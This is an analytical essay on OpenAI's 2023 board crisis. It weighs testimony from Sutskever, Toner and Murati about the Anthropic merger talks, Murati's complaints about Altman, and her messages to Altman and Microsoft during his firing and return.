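Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* suggested that the obstacles were probably the two companies' agreements with investors. That is a reasonable guess, since Microsoft's contract gave it the right to approve any OpenAI merger, but nobody on the call has publicly confirmed it.

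Toner disputed Sutskever's account on X after the transcript came out. She wrote that she was not the one who made the call with Anthropic happen, and that she disagreed with his recollection that the other directors were supportive. She did not deny that the call took place.

Her first objection contradicts the headlines more than the testimony. Sutskever had said that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, but Marketing AI Institute reported that he had identified her as the one who suggested the merger. Her second objection does conflict with his testimony, because the two recall the mood of the same conversations differently.

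Sutskever's account of who approached whom differs from a report The Information published during the crisis, which said that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. The board had also approached Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI before it settled on Shear. The Information's account is consistent with Toner's denial, since another director could have arranged the call. But the reporter did not name her source, and Sutskever had admitted that he did not know who made the first contact.

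Toner's trial testimony narrows the dispute further. She said she had considered Amodei as a possible chief executive and thought him "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, a short repost of coverage by The Verge. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, an AI-generated summary of an AOL report, adds that former directors called the possible merger "extremely risky" and that Toner described a late-night call about it. The summary is a weak source for exact wording, but it is consistent with her other statements. Toner could have thought a merger worth discussing without supporting it, and a colleague who hated the idea might easily have mistaken her interest for support.

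The other participants have added little. In the reported testimony, McCauley said Murati's reluctance to stay on as interim chief executive pushed the board toward drastic options, but did not describe her own view of the merger. Neither D'Angelo nor Anthropic appears to have given a public account of the call. In 2025, The Information reported Anthropic's "excitement", but it was quoting Sutskever's deposition, so that detail still depends on his memory alone.

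### Why OpenAI's lawyer asked about it

Before asking about the merger, Eddy asked Sutskever about Toner's connections. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, under Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. In 2021 she took over his seat on OpenAI's board. Eddy also brought up Toner's October paper and her remark about the mission. Agnolucci repeatedly objected that such questions were irrelevant and a waste of time.

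The questions could help the defense because Musk's lawyers were citing the old board's distrust of Altman as evidence that he was dishonest. If the directors had ties to a competitor, praised it in public and were ready to give it control of OpenAI within days of the firing, jurors might doubt their motives and discount their opinion of him. The merger talks also made the board look reckless, whatever its motives.

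The Anthropic talks are poor evidence that the directors fired Altman for Anthropic's benefit. In every public account, the merger proposal came after the firing, when the board was struggling to find a chief executive whom the staff would accept. Sutskever said he had heard "speculation" that Anthropic had contacted directors that November, but nothing definitive. A plan to help Anthropic would also have depended on Sutskever, the one director who clearly opposed the merger. He was the director who first took his complaints to Toner, wrote the memo and supplied the fourth vote.

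## Murati's part before, during and after the firing

Murati had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but she had been unhappy with his management for more than a year. In a document dated 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, she listed her complaints, and she apparently gave the list to Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes much of it.

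### What she told Altman in 2022

Murati wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" was causing chaos and churn. She said OpenAI talked about focus but in practice tried to do everything fast, because of constant pressure to change priorities and move people between projects. She also said Altman and the executive team disagreed on how important the applied AI team was.

Another complaint was about revenue. The goal people at OpenAI cited most often was $100 million, and Murati described Altman's position as "it didn't matter how we got to this number". According to the transcript of her deposition, reported by GeekWire, Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI must reach the target to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. If he was reporting Microsoft's view correctly, he had a strong reason to push for revenue.

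Murati asked for modest remedies. She wanted Altman to bring his concerns directly to her, because "I don't want to find out from others", and to "get informed" and propose changes through official channels. She wrote that he often told her some person or team was failing, but also said in the same conversation that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. When he was unsure, she wanted him to come to her and set up detailed reviews until he understood the situation.

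All of this assumed that Altman would stay in charge. It would also have strengthened Murati's position, because more of what he knew about the company would have come through her.

In the published passages of the 2022 document, Murati did not accuse Altman of lying. But when asked in testimony whether by the fall of 2023 she saw him as candid, truthful and honest with her, she answered "Not always", Harrison Dupré reported. Either her view of him had worsened or she had been more tactful when writing to her boss. Sutskever claimed in the Altman memo that Altman retaliated subtly after feedback from her. That would help explain why she took her concerns elsewhere, but it is unclear whether the feedback was the 2022 document.

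### Her talks with the directors

Murati's contacts with the board became widely known in March 2024, when The New York Times reported that she had approached the directors with concerns about Altman in the weeks before the firing. According to The Decoder (2024), the newspaper's sources also said she had written Altman a private memo. That memo may have been the 2022 document.

Murati responded the same evening in a Slack message to OpenAI staff. She denied having complained to the board about Altman's management, as Fortune (2024) noted in an article on her departure that September.

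Toner's testimony makes a broad version of that denial hard to accept. She said under oath that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own concerns, and that the directors' conversations with Murati were "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam". Toner took part in those conversations, so her account is firsthand, but she has an interest in sharing responsibility for a decision that went badly.

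Murati could still truthfully make the narrower claim that she never brought the directors a complaint, even if she told them a great deal in answer to their questions. Sutskever had started the process by going to Toner, and the directors could have called Murati to check what he told them.

There is less evidence of exactly what she said. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a short summary of Hagey's reporting, states that she told the board that Altman's management had caused years of dysfunction and that Brockman went around her to Altman. The complaint about Brockman resembles what she had written in 2022 about concerns bypassing her. Neither complaint was a request to fire anyone, but directors already considering firing Altman would have found both useful.

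### What she knew about the plan

Sutskever's trial testimony is the main evidence that Murati knew someone wanted Altman removed, but press accounts differ on how long the two had discussed removing him. Reuters reported that Sutskever had discussed it with her "for a long time". The business site CTech reported that they had talked about Altman's leadership for a long time and then discussed removing him.

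The difference matters because senior staff often talk at length about a difficult boss, but doing so about replacing him suggests a shared aim. In both versions, Murati knew that a board member was considering removing Altman. She had also given that board member most of the screenshots in his memo.

Nothing published so far shows that Murati knew the board had decided to remove Altman, as opposed to considering it, before the directors told her on the evening of 16 November.

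She apparently told no one until shortly before noon on Friday, when she called Nadella and Scott to warn them. Scott wrote to colleagues that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". His email is good evidence that she was distressed, but not that the decision had just surprised her, because by then she had known about it for more than half a day.

### The interim post

Murati accepted the job, or at least did not refuse it in time to stop the announcement. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. Field's article does not date that conversation. If it was on Thursday night, the directors went ahead knowing their new chief executive had doubts. If it was later, Murati took the job first and added the condition after she saw how the staff reacted.

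Over the weekend, Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and tried to bring Altman back. She used her new position as the board's interim chief executive to rehire him. On Sunday, two days after the firing, Altman asked her by text message whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. It is unclear from the published messages what job she had given him.

The board then replaced her with Shear as she was moving quickly to get Altman reinstated, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Her reluctance to stay on, which McCauley also described, gave the directors another reason to look for someone else.

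### The messages to Altman

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, beginning on Sunday 19 November. The best-known exchange became a joke online after the trial exhibits came out, and some people set the texts to music, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

Altman asked Murati, "can you indicate directionally good or bad?", adding that Nadella and others were anxious. She replied, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." She was telling him how his chances looked, though out of context the reply can look like her opinion of the firing. At the time, the directors were in a meeting that Altman had asked to join, but they did not want him there.

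Field puts this exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning. That time is probably in Universal Time, which would make it 6:30 on Sunday evening in San Francisco. The earlier time fits Murati's message that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place "tonight", since they appointed Shear on Sunday.

Murati gave Altman a good deal of inside information. She told him that the directors had explained to her at length their objections to him and "why you can't be ceo". She described his successor as a "rando twitch guy". When he asked whether it was time to send the board the employee letter, she said it would not matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi".

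The board had made Murati interim chief executive, and she was reporting its thinking to Altman while it was trying to keep him out. In the published exchange, Altman offered to "just walk away if that helps". She did not accept the offer, and told him she was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

The messages are a less reliable guide to Murati's own opinion of Altman. She was writing to a man who might soon be her boss again, and she presented the case against him as the directors'. In the passages that Field quotes, she did not tell him that some of it had come from her.

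### The messages to Microsoft

Murati also wrote to Nadella between 17 and 20 November, and she sent most of the messages in that thread. In one she told him she was "not putting [her] name on this", as Field quotes it. Field takes "this" to mean the board's Sunday statement, in which the directors stood by the firing and blamed Altman's "lack of transparency". If so, Murati refused to endorse the board's reasons and told OpenAI's largest investor so.

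On Monday employees sent the board their letter, with Murati's name first among the signatures. They criticized how the board had removed Altman and Brockman. They also objected that the directors had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company", although she had been unwilling to continue without conditions.

Early that day Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". When he asked, "For real this time?", she answered that it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed "our petition". Her use of "our" suggests that she saw herself as one of the letter's organizers, and she was now keeping Microsoft informed about the effort to force the directors out.

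Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the "joint" OpenAI team. "It's very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon," she wrote, meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who had his own AI company. Nadella had already announced jobs for Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, so their return was uncertain. This message is the best support for her later claim that she was trying to hold the company together, because she asked for help keeping the researchers rather than for Altman's job.

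### Her explanation under oath

The jury watched Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. She stood by her criticisms of Altman and said they concerned management. She said she had "an incredibly hard job" and had been asking him to "lead with clarity" and not undermine her (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

Murati testified that she had still wanted Altman to remain chief executive. According to Khaleej Times, OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and she was worried about "the company completely blowing up". Robertson and colleagues reported that she also said the directors had not followed "a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the firing.

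The company was in real danger, because researchers had resigned on Friday and many other employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would leave too. But Murati, like Sutskever, added to the danger by signing the employee letter.

Her complaint about transparency is weaker. According to her own text message, the directors had explained all their reasons to her by Sunday evening, and she had given them some of the material behind those reasons. The complaint makes more sense on behalf of the staff and Microsoft, because the board had given them no examples of Altman's conduct. She may also have meant that the explanation came too late or that it did not convince her.

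Murati testified that after Altman returned, he still took too long over decisions or avoided controversial ones, and told people what they wanted to hear. She worked under him for about ten more months before leaving, and later co-founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. Running a rival company gives her a motive to criticize Altman, but no obvious motive to say that she wanted him to keep his job. That claim does, however, protect her from blame for the firing.

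Murati gave an interview to Bloomberg on 4 June 2026, which The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) called her first major media appearance since leaving OpenAI. According to 凤凰网科技, she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. She also said that, however messy things looked from outside, she had known at every point that she needed to provide stability and get the team back to work.

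### Toner's criticism

Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing, and "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her talks with the directors had contributed to the firing. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realizing "that she was the wind". In Toner's view, Murati failed to understand, "either willfully or not", that it was partly up to her to make the decision legitimate.

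The texts show that Murati was very active, at least from Sunday onward, but on Altman's behalf. That contradicts the word "passive", though Toner's criticism fairly describes how little Murati did for the board. She was the one person who could have told the staff, as their acting chief executive, that she too had found Altman unreliable. If she had, some of them might have hesitated to sign a letter supporting him.

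But Toner was asking a lot of Murati. The directors had made the decision without her, then wanted her to persuade employees of something they themselves had not properly explained in public. Murati was waiting for the directors to justify the firing, while Toner expected Murati's support to help justify it, and neither got what she wanted.

### Did she change sides?

Fortune wrote in 2024 that, whatever Murati had told the board, she "quickly switched back to Team Altman". On this reading, she helped to bring about the firing and stopped supporting it when the staff revolted. The strongest evidence for this reading is Sutskever's testimony about discussing Altman's removal with her, followed by Toner's account of her influence on the directors. The screenshots and her acceptance of the interim post are also consistent with it.

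Murati says she wanted Altman to behave differently and keep his job. The best support for this is her 2022 document, because she wrote it long before the crisis and every remedy in it depended on his staying. Her handling of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute is also consistent with it, because she dealt with the immediate problem herself. Peters reported that when Kwon's account did not match Altman's, she made sure the model went through safety review.

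The text messages are the most vivid evidence that Murati supported Altman, but they don't establish what she had hoped for in October. Her exchanges with Altman and her messages to Scott about the petition date from after the firing, when OpenAI was already losing people, so they show only what she wanted by then. The 2022 document is too early to settle the question, since she could have given up on changing Altman at some point in the following year.

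Murati does not ask for Altman's dismissal in any published message, and Toner's reported testimony does not describe her asking for it either. That makes it more likely that she never sought it. But if Sutskever's testimony is right, she knew that Altman might be removed and kept talking to people who could remove him. She can fairly say that the board made the decision without her, but it is hard to believe that she did not see where her complaints might lead.
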